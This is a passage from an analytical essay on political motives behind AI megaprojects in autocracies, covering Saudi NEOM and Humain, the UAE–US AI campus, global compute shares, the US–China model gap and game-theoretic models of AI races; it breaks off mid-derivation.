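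These successes had causes besides fear. Spies had given Soviet physicists a description of a working American plutonium bomb, so Beria could check their results against it, which Saddam could not do. According to Hymans, the Soviet leadership also respected the scientists' professional independence, even though it gave other citizens very little freedom. Both programmes had priority for materials and skilled workers in a large industrial economy, and both ended in tests that nobody could fake.

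Later, the Soviet attempt to land people on the Moon failed. The leadership divided the work between rival design bureaus, the program had less money than Apollo, and Korolev died in 1966. All four test flights of the N1 Moon rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. The same political system produced both results, so coercion is a poor predictor of success.

The bomb also had an advantage over OGAS, the Soviet computer network that ministries obstructed, because one protected organisation could build it, while OGAS needed every ministry to cooperate. A single well-supplied laboratory can likewise train an AI model, but using AI throughout a government requires cooperation across ministries, as OGAS did.

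### What carries over to AI

Data centres should be easier to build than reactors because they consist largely of repeated halls, racks and cooling units, and the chips arrive finished from a factory. Flyvbjerg and colleagues name data centres as a modular type that still needs study, so nobody knows yet whether their overruns are closer to those of solar farms or of other IT projects. A gigawatt campus also needs substations, water and perhaps its own power plant. If it depends on a new nuclear reactor, it takes on the reactor's risks, because the halls can't operate without electricity.

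Building a data centre in modules also lets a government stop early. The first 50 megawatts can earn money on their own, whereas a half-built dam holds back no water and a custom-designed city such as Saudi Arabia's NEOM may need most of its parts before people want to live there. Continuing to build is therefore a better sign of political motives for data centres than for older megaprojects. Because a government that wants customers can wait for the first hall to fill before it orders the next, one that keeps adding halls while the first stands empty probably has another reason to build.

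Gaddafi failed to build a nuclear bomb and couldn't buy a finished one, but a government with poor universities and frightened officials can buy the same chips as an American company, and often hire the supplier's engineers to install them. Owning a data centre is therefore probably easier for weak states than the record of nuclear programmes suggests. Depending on foreigners is still risky, however. During Libya's conflict with Egypt in 1977, Egyptian staff at the Libyan nuclear establishment effectively went on strike. Chip suppliers, or their governments, can likewise refuse to deliver.

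Training a frontier model is closer to the work that Hymans describes, because it depends on experts whom a ruler can't easily replace or judge. They are also more mobile than Stalin's physicists, who could not leave. By 1974, when Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered the development of a nuclear bomb, many of the country's best nuclear scientists had moved abroad, helped by international programmes for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. An AI researcher with an offer from a foreign company can leave after the first threat. A government could close the border, as the Soviet Union did, but it would then struggle to recruit anyone from outside. It could instead offer high pay and real independence, but a ruler who fears capable subordinates may find the independence harder to grant than the money.

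On the other hand, a ruler can check his AI experts' work in a way Saddam could not, by having officials compare the national model with foreign ones. The developers can cheat by training the model on known test questions, but this is hard to do with questions they have never seen.

AI differs most from earlier megaprojects in how soon it loses its value. A road that is empty in its eighth year may be busy in its twentieth. If chips are useful for five years and spend one of them in a warehouse waiting for a power line, they lose a fifth of their working life. A road built to last 40 years would lose only a fortieth from the same delay. Models lose their value even faster than chips. North Korea took 29 years to produce a bomb based on 1940s physics, and the bomb still deters invaders. But if a state took even five years to match today's best model, few people would want to use the result.

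## The Gulf monarchies' AI programmes

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are a good test of whether rulers build AI for their own security. In both countries, a ruling family controls the budget, the state's investment funds and the main AI company. No election can remove these rulers, but their relatives can, as when senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964 and the ruling family of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, replaced its ruler with his brother in 1966. Both governments have also spent heavily on spectacular construction, and the Saudi government recently shelved the most ambitious of these projects while putting more money into data centres.

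### The Line

In October 2017, four months after becoming Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman announced NEOM, a development about the size of Belgium in the country's northwest. Its centrepiece was The Line, a city 170 kilometres long inside two parallel skyscrapers. Heise's *Saudi Arabia significantly scales back Neom* gives the planned height as 500 metres and mentions a cruise ship harbour and a football stadium high above the ground. The projected cost was once more than $1 trillion (Martin 2026, *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*).

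NEOM's executives once expected 1.5 million residents by 2030. In 2024 they lowered the forecast to 300,000, and the target is now at most 100,000. In May 2026 people familiar with the matter told Martin that NEOM had put off further work on The Line until after 2030. The company is redesigning the skyscrapers, but it is unclear when it will finish or when the project will get new funding. The ski resort of Trojena, which was to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, will also get no new investment before 2031.

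NEOM's remaining plans are more practical. It intends to spend about $3 billion on Oxagon, an industrial city with a port on the Red Sea, and Saudi Arabia is investing in utilities and data connections there to attract AI companies. According to Heise, citing the Financial Times, the crown prince also wants data centres on the site of The Line, where operators could cool them with seawater and run them on cheap renewable electricity.

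The main reason for the cuts was money. Oil was fairly cheap, the budget deficit was widening, foreigners had invested less than the government expected, and some of the projects looked unfeasible. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the $900 billion state fund that controls NEOM, also stopped financing a golf league after spending $5 billion on it, and suspended plans for a giant cube-shaped building in Riyadh.

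### Humain and the Abu Dhabi campus

The PIF founded the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Its partners include Nvidia, Amazon, Cisco and Elon Musk's xAI. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon.

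The Saudi government does not want to pay for all of this. A financial adviser told Hancock that the PIF had asked its companies to draw less on state money. Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion for data centres from local and foreign investors, and to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is priced at $30 billion. At that rate, the planned 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, a fifth of the PIF's assets, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 83 megawatts, though loans could make it go further. Total investment in the kingdom's data centres since 2016 is just over 16 billion riyals (about $4.3 billion), according to a ministry figure in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

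Abu Dhabi's plan is a single 5-gigawatt project, the UAE–US AI Campus. The American and Emirati presidents attended its launch in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as part of a technology framework between the two governments. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the Emirati president's brother, controls G42, the AI company that leads the project. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster known as Stargate UAE, has OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

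Both programmes depend on chips that American companies sell under American export rules. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology. In 2026 Washington moved the UAE into a more trusted export category, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that experts see a sale as a way for it to keep its access to chips after that. Saudi Arabia doesn't yet have the same status. An analyst told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

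### Gigawatts on paper

In October 2026, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* found that the region had the land, power and capital for data centres, but that its project pipeline was still almost entirely at the design stage.

Saudi Arabia's communications ministry publishes figures for data-centre capacity in operation, which cover ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026) gives the ministry's totals as 68 megawatts in 2021, 440 at the end of 2025 and 467 in the first quarter of 2026. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) dates the 467 megawatts to early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

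The kingdom aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.9 by 2034. To reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 133 megawatts every quarter, five times what it added in the first quarter of 2026. Al-Kinani reports that this growth may require another 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of generating capacity, as well as substations and batteries.

Builders have finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers are now testing the equipment, and as of early December 2026 nobody had confirmed that the site was operating. The developer, G42's subsidiary Khazna, is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

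| | Announced | Stage in late 2026 | Confirmed as operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, all data centres | 3 GW by 2030, 6.9 GW by 2034 | Various | 467 MW (early 2026) |
| Humain's Oxagon campus | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | None |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | First 200 MW built and in testing | None |

Al-Kinani puts Saudi Arabia's 467 megawatts at 47% of the total for the Middle East and North Africa, which implies about one gigawatt for the whole region. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would be five times as large. But its first two buildings went up in roughly a year and a half, quick for construction on this scale, so the gap between announced and operating capacity is weak evidence of a political motive. Still, because of that gap, foreign governments shouldn't treat the announced gigawatts as computing power that either country already has.

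### Missiles and a closed strait

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also declared in March that facilities linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets.

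In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The UAE is changing the plan, six people told Reuters, and will probably build a network of data centres around the country instead of one campus covering 26 square kilometres. The first phase would stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials are considering underground halls, air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would take. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

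Construction continued during the war, with state-backed companies in the UAE taking measures to protect their workers, according to a Bloomberg report in Al-Eqtisadiah. Khazna said it had seen no drop in demand or customer confidence. Foreign investors were more divided, and some preferred to wait. Winston Ma, an investor and professor at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, these giant projects could become high-tech property with no servers inside.

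Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas passes, made Oxagon's Red Sea port more valuable, because ships can reach it without passing through the strait. The closure also did serious economic damage. By June the strait was opening up and oil prices had fallen to their pre-war level, but MEED reported in an October headline that the closure had wiped out growth in 2026. A government short of money has less to spend on data centres, though it also has more reason to look for income that doesn't depend on shipping oil and gas.

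The war has also encouraged the Gulf states to invest in AI abroad. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute, describes a €40 billion Emirati investment package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt of data centres. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has joined French partners in a plan for up to 3 gigawatts across France.

### Political motives in Saudi Arabia

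NEOM's timing suggests a political motive more strongly than Humain's does. The crown prince announced NEOM soon after displacing his cousin as heir to the throne, and less than two weeks later the authorities detained scores of princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel, accusing them of corruption. A new heir with many resentful relatives had reason to show that he was in charge of the country's future. But he had already published a programme for reducing the kingdom's dependence on oil in 2016, and NEOM could simply have been its next step. Humain's founding coincided with a visit by President Trump and a worldwide shortage of computing power, and it followed no comparable upheaval.

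The Saudi government worked on The Line for years despite its extraordinary cost before stopping. It is too early to know whether the government would persist with Humain at a loss, because the company is only a year and a half old and has found some outside customers. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports a preliminary agreement under which Nebius, an AI cloud company, would take up to half of Oxagon's first 100 megawatts. In October, Humain announced up to 84 more megawatts of Nvidia equipment, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts in a Saudi AI zone by 2028.

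Some future demand for Saudi data centres may depend on Saudi funding. Humain is preparing a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, and its chief executive says the fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres or to employing people in the kingdom. A start-up's decision to rent Saudi chips in exchange for investment is weak evidence that anyone else would want them. But suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and the arrangement can be profitable if the start-ups succeed.

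The Line's design strongly favoured appearance over use. Its mirrored wall would be visible for miles, but the shape is a poor one for a city because residents at opposite ends would live 170 kilometres apart. Humain's buildings at Oxagon are visually plain. They stand in an industrial zone beside a port, and builders can add them in stages as customers arrive. Any display value in Humain's programme comes mostly from the number of gigawatts and the names of the foreign partners.

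The government has been more open about the gap between plans and results for data centres than for NEOM. Journalists learned of NEOM's lower population target and the halt to The Line from insiders, and the company did not respond to Martin's request for comment. For data centres, the communications ministry publishes the operating total, which anyone can compare with the targets. A government that wanted only praise would have little reason to publish it. However, the figures don't show how heavily the machines are used, so they would not reveal half-empty computing centres like China's.

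### Political motives in the UAE

The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, long before the current boom. It launched its AI campus during President Trump's visit, which suggests that the rulers had an American audience in mind. No riots or public quarrel in the ruling family preceded the launch.

Sheikh Tahnoun's role could still serve the president's security within the family. In a monarchy where a brother once replaced a ruler, control of a large company gives a powerful brother a reason to be content with his position. It also means that someone the president trusts controls a sensitive technology. But Sheikh Tahnoun had great wealth and influence without the campus, and foreign partners may prefer to deal with someone who can get decisions made. The arrangement doesn't show that the president would have built less if another relative had run G42.

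The UAE has continued to build even though the war has raised the cost and risk. It is too early to tell whether it is persisting despite poor returns, because the first 200 megawatts are only now approaching operation. Preparations for the next phase have begun while engineers are still testing the first buildings. This early start is less suspicious because OpenAI announced in 2025 that one gigawatt of the campus would host its Stargate project, and it says it is making good progress in the UAE. However, OpenAI has since reduced its plans for Stargate sites in other countries, and the first phase of the Emirati campus reportedly no longer carries the Stargate name. The next year or two should show whether G42 waits for signed contracts before it builds the remaining 4 gigawatts.

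The design of Stargate UAE is mostly practical rather than for show. G42's partners displayed the project at its launch, and a 2025 energy exhibition in Abu Dhabi included a model of it. But the UAE kept the real site out of public view, and it now wants to put parts of the project underground, where passers-by would not see them. The rulers seem to want computers that keep working under attack, at least for the government's own data.

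The missile attacks explain the dispersal of the campus better than patronage does. Engineers would spread out a target to limit the damage from an attack, and the mountains that could shelter new sites are in the north and northeast. Dispersal could also send contracts and land payments to the ruling families of the smaller emirates, so someone who saw only a map of the sites might mistake it for patronage.

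G42 has nearly kept its promise to start operating the first 200 megawatts in 2026, with the buildings ready in early December. It has been less open about the rest of the project. Six people described a major redesign to Reuters, while the company would say only that it was continuously reviewing the details. Wartime secrecy is a reasonable excuse for hiding the new locations, but less so for not giving a completion date for the full 5 gigawatts.

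### Energy, oil income and American protection

Economics explains much of what both countries are doing. They have land, energy and a great deal of capital, all of which AI companies need. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area. If local opposition and crowded power grids slow construction in the United States, some of it will move abroad, and the Gulf is an obvious destination.

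Cheap power is a good reason for the Gulf states to build the first gigawatt of data centres, but a less certain reason to build five. They can't sell the gas they burn to power data centres, and a campus that uses a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now will need new power plants. American rules also limit which customers the Gulf states may serve with American chips.

Officials say the programmes are meant to provide income after oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The closure of the strait made this argument more persuasive, because a country can sell computing over a cable when its tankers are stuck in port, though an enemy can cut cables too. The investments in Germany and France fit the same motive. They may earn money,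 but they employ few Emiratis and most Emiratis will never see them, so they do little to reward supporters at home or impress the public.

A profitable AI industry would also help the rulers politically, because it could replace some of the oil money that lets both families govern with little taxation. A ruler seeking either diversification or regime security would therefore have reason to back the same projects, so Humain's search for paying customers doesn't show which goal the crown prince cares about more.

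A third reading is that the AI deals bind the United States to defending the monarchies. This resembles David's omnibalancing, in which leaders of weak states choose allies who can help them stay in power. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China, put money into American data centres and may let American companies own most of G42. Gulf funds are also among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Companies with that much at stake in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would have reason to lobby Washington on behalf of those governments.

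MEED's *Gulf stakes early claim to sovereign digital leadership* (2026) describes the region as moving faster than almost any other to secure sovereign control over cloud and AI systems. The possible sale of G42 is a particularly informative test of how much that control matters to the ruling family. A family that put control first would not want foreigners to own most of its leading AI company. If the sale goes ahead, it will suggest that the family values chips, money and American support more than control. It won't show which of the three mattered most, since Nvidia's chips alone could be reason enough to sell.

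Evidence from the war is mixed on whether such ties protect the Gulf monarchies. American companies' data centres did not deter Iran, which attacked some of them and threatened others because they were American. Nobody knows whether Washington would have defended the UAE less vigorously without the campus, because American troops were already there. Washington eased chip exports to the UAE in the middle of the war, so the war at least did not end the partnership.

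Protection from Iranian missiles benefits everyone who lives in the UAE, so it counts as national security as much as regime security. The alliance with the United States serves the rulers in particular if it makes Washington less likely to press for political reform, or to abandon them during an uprising, as it abandoned Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011. This is a plausible reason for them to want American companies in the country. Neither government has publicly confirmed this motive, and rulers who held it would be unlikely to say so.

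### After the cancelled city

The halt to The Line is good evidence that the Saudi government responds to cost, since a ruler who pursued prestige at any price would have kept building. The halt also counts against patronage as the main reason for the project. In Robinson and Torvik's white-elephant model, a ruler abandons a project if its losses are too large. The Line's losses may have been that large, but a project likely to be abandoned for that reason was a poor way to guarantee anyone's income. MEED's *Saudi Arabia redirects towards AI* (2026) describes the shift in spending as "not painless" for the projects market, so the crown prince was willing to disappoint contractors.

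Mohammed bin Salman may also have needed The Line less by 2026, if it was partly meant to show the royal family who was in charge. He had been heir for nine years and had sidelined his main rivals. The shortage of money explains the timing at least as well, because the same review cut a ski resort and the golf league lost its funding in the same month.

The surviving projects give a better idea of his priorities. The port earns money and carries trade that can't pass through the strait. But the kingdom will also host Expo 2030, a world's fair, and the 2034 football World Cup, which both require a lot of building for foreign visitors and television cameras. The government may feel bound by its promises to the organisers. Even so, it is still pursuing projects whose purpose is to be seen, though it has given up some that it could no longer afford.

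The finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said in 2025 that the government had no "ego" about its projects and would defer or cancel them "without blinking". An insider told the Financial Times that the changes to NEOM showed the government's ability to adapt. Both remarks present a failure as competence, and the data centres make that claim easier to believe, because visitors to the site of The Line may one day see a working industry instead of an abandoned foundation. The Line's political purpose was to present the crown prince as the man modernising the country. AI could therefore serve that purpose instead, at a lower cost and with foreign companies sharing the risk.

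Humain's planned share sale could help to distinguish profit from the government's other motives. To list in New York, the company will have to publish audited accounts, which will let private investors see how much of its capacity outside customers pay for. If those investors stay away, Humain may cut its 2034 target of 6 gigawatts, much as the government scaled back The Line. If the PIF instead pays for all of it, profit will be a much less convincing explanation for the programme.

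## Effects on the international AI race

A ruler who builds AI to stay in power affects the rest of the world mainly if the programme makes other countries build faster or take less care. Whether it does depends partly on who sets the pace of AI development, and American companies currently set it.

### Who pays

The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or 2% of American GDP, on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper puts this year's worldwide spending on data centres by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion. The American companies have raised their plans since the June estimate. Figures that Fortune published in October total up to $740 billion for just four of them.

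No government's spending on AI comes close to that of the American companies. China has put more than $150 billion into its AI industry since 2014 and added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. Together these come to less than a third of what the American companies are spending in one year. Beijing's planned $295 billion network of data centres would cost about $59 billion a year over five years. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion, which the American companies spend in 16 days. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one.

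State budgets leave out a lot of support, such as cheap land, discounted electricity and loans from state banks. Even if this support tripled the cost of the Chinese plan, the total would be only about a quarter of the American figure.

### Where the chips are

Companies can cancel spending plans, so the chips they already have are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites a research group that tracks computing power and estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5%. Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

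The Chinese share is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large clusters gave China 15%, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such counts as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute) into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so even the highest smuggling estimate would give China only about a sixth of the world's compute. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could bring Chinese companies close to the American ones (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

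Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

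### A gap of months

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their share of AI chips would suggest. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models against American ones, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model only four months older.

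Both Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

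The size of the gap depends on the test. On one mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. On a test of translating programs into other programming languages, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Unpublished questions are better evidence because developers can't train on them. CAISI isn't neutral, though. Its parent agency, NIST, describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

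The gap may have shrunk since those tests. In July, analysts thought that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow it within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it had matched an American closed model within 93 days.

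Chinese developers are three to eight months behind, depending on the measure. Following probably takes less compute than leading, since the follower already knows which methods work. But a follower this close can still put pressure on the leader.

### The share that regime security can explain

Private companies rather than government ministries built the leading Chinese models. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion by July. Investors who pay that much expect the company to make profits, regardless of what the Chinese Communist Party wants from it.

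By a rough calculation, regime security in autocracies directly explains a few per cent of the world's AI build-up. State telecoms companies own about a third of China's data-centre capacity. If they also held a third of its AI compute, and had bought all of it to protect the Communist Party, that would be about 3% of the world total. The Gulf states would add little, because their operating capacity is still small. The Chinese figure would be higher if it included private companies' responses to political signals, and lower if it allowed for state companies' interest in revenue.

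Autocracies can also help American companies build data centres faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI. If the ruling family hosts American companies partly to keep American support, its pursuit of security also speeds up American AI. The effect is limited because the companies could build elsewhere, and the war with Iran may remove the UAE's advantage. In a scenario where fighting delays construction by a year and raises insurance costs, the UAE drops from first to sixth among the ten countries compared.

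### Votes and data centres in the United States

An elected government that fears losing power also has political reasons to speed up AI development. AI investment worth 2% of GDP supports growth and share prices before an election, and voters may reward a leader who beats a foreign rival. But voters' dislike of data centres near their homes is a political reason to hold back. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess Chinese models and the state of international competition, which gives the government an official measure of the American lead. This is weak evidence of an electoral motive, because any government worried about Chinese military power would want the same information.

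Whatever the motive, Washington's financial help seems too small to have caused the boom. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life. An immediate tax deduction for equipment adds $61 million to that value, and typical state tax breaks add $338 million. A moderate tariff on servers would subtract $172 million. A 5% rise in revenue would add about $850 million, or 8.5%, so revenue from customers matters more than any of these policies.

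Governments have more influence over delays, and each year of waiting costs such a project about $550 million. A president who wanted faster AI for political reasons would therefore gain more from quick permits and grid connections than from subsidies. American political incentives probably speed up AI somewhat, but companies expecting large profits would build quickly under almost any president.

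### Control at home and suspicion abroad

A government's efforts to protect itself can also speed up an AI race by alarming other countries. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that how easily outsiders can tell a country's civilian technology from its military technology depends partly on the technology. It also depends on how far the state controls private companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. If a government can order any company to help the army, other countries have reason to treat all of that country's AI as military.

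Since the 1990s, the United States had approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. Kot argues that American officials found this distinction harder to maintain as Xi Jinping tied business and the armed forces more closely to the state. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China.

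Beijing controlled companies partly to build national strength, but its crackdown on technology companies from 2020 also removed possible rivals to the party. To the extent that the party was protecting itself, its concern for its own security helped cause the American chip restrictions, which gave Beijing a stronger reason to develop chips at home. Kot's evidence comes from a single case and can't rule out the simpler explanation that Washington would have restricted chips anyway once China became a serious competitor.

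### Speed against safety

The standard model of an AI race explains why suspicion between rivals is dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

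score = c − s

A team can therefore win by being better or by being more reckless. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Teams give up safety until a better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, n teams settle at

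s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) would each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk.

Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, where Δ is the gap in their capabilities. That isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, which is low when the runner-up is close behind.

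For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity never makes things worse. Openness is safer than private knowledge only in the second row, where the teams are less hostile and recklessness brings a large advantage.

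AI developers today know a lot about each other because outsiders test their models within days of release. If the theoretical model is right, China affects American safety more by being only months behind the United States than by having a tenth of the world's compute.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that there is only one winner and that every precaution slows a team down, although customers also pay for reliable products. It also assumes that every team must race, so it cannot explain when two governments might both hold back.

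### When racing brings a political benefit

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it expects the other to. Many people instead think of a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The invented numbers below illustrate how a political benefit changes a trust dilemma. Without one, each state gets 4 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that state A's ruler gains an extra benefit p from racing, because the programme helps him stay in power. In each cell, A's result comes first:

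| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3 + p, 0 | 1 + p, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 for restraint and 3 + p for racing, so A keeps to mutual restraint only if p is at most 1. If p is 2, A races whatever B does, because racing gives it 5 instead of 4 if B holds back and 3 instead of 0 if B races. B gets no political benefit from racing, but it can foresee A's choice and races too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. A's ruler therefore gets 3, less than the 4 he would get from mutual restraint. He would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint only if p were above 3.

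Even a small benefit makes restraint fragile. Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q) + p. A therefore restrains itself only if

q ≥ (1 + p) / 2

With no political benefit (p = 0), A has to be at least 50% sure of B. If p is 0.5, it has to be at least 75% sure, and if p is 1, completely sure.

Compensating A for holding back can make mutual restraint stable again if the payment is at least p − 1. At p = 2 the minimum payment is 1, but A would still have to be certain that B will hold back too. A payment of 2 would bring the required confidence back to 50%. Mutual racing remains possible either way, because a state that expects the other to race will still race.

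B can't easily pay this by itself. Moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint raises B's payoff by 3, but if B pays A more than 1, it is left with less than the payoff of 3 it could get by racing alone and keeping the money. Larger payments have to come from someone else or be made in a form that B can't take back. A ruler who expects compensation also has reason to exaggerate p.

### Display and fear of the technology

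The example assumes that the ruler has to race to get the political benefit, p. But a ruler who wants AI for display seldom needs a frontier model. When he doesn't need one, he gets p whether or not he races at the frontier, so p makes him no less willing to hold back.

A project announced for display can still start a race if the other side mistakes it for a real buildup. In the example, B will hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that A is holding back too. If A announces five gigawatts of computing capacity, B may no longer be that sure, even if A never orders the chips.

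A ruler may also fear that advanced AI would weaken his own position, as some people think the Chinese party should, and this fear lowers p. If racing brings a benefit of 2 and the fear subtracts 1.5, p is 0.5 and restraint is possible again. If the fear is larger than the benefit, p is negative. When p is −0.5, A needs only 25% confidence in B, and when p is below −1, A would hold back even if B raced. This seems unlikely for any government that expects a rival to use AI against it.

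### A rival's lead as a threat to the regime

For some rulers, falling behind could mean losing power. In the example, suppose that A gets −r instead of 0 if it holds back while B races. Without any political benefit, A then restrains itself only if

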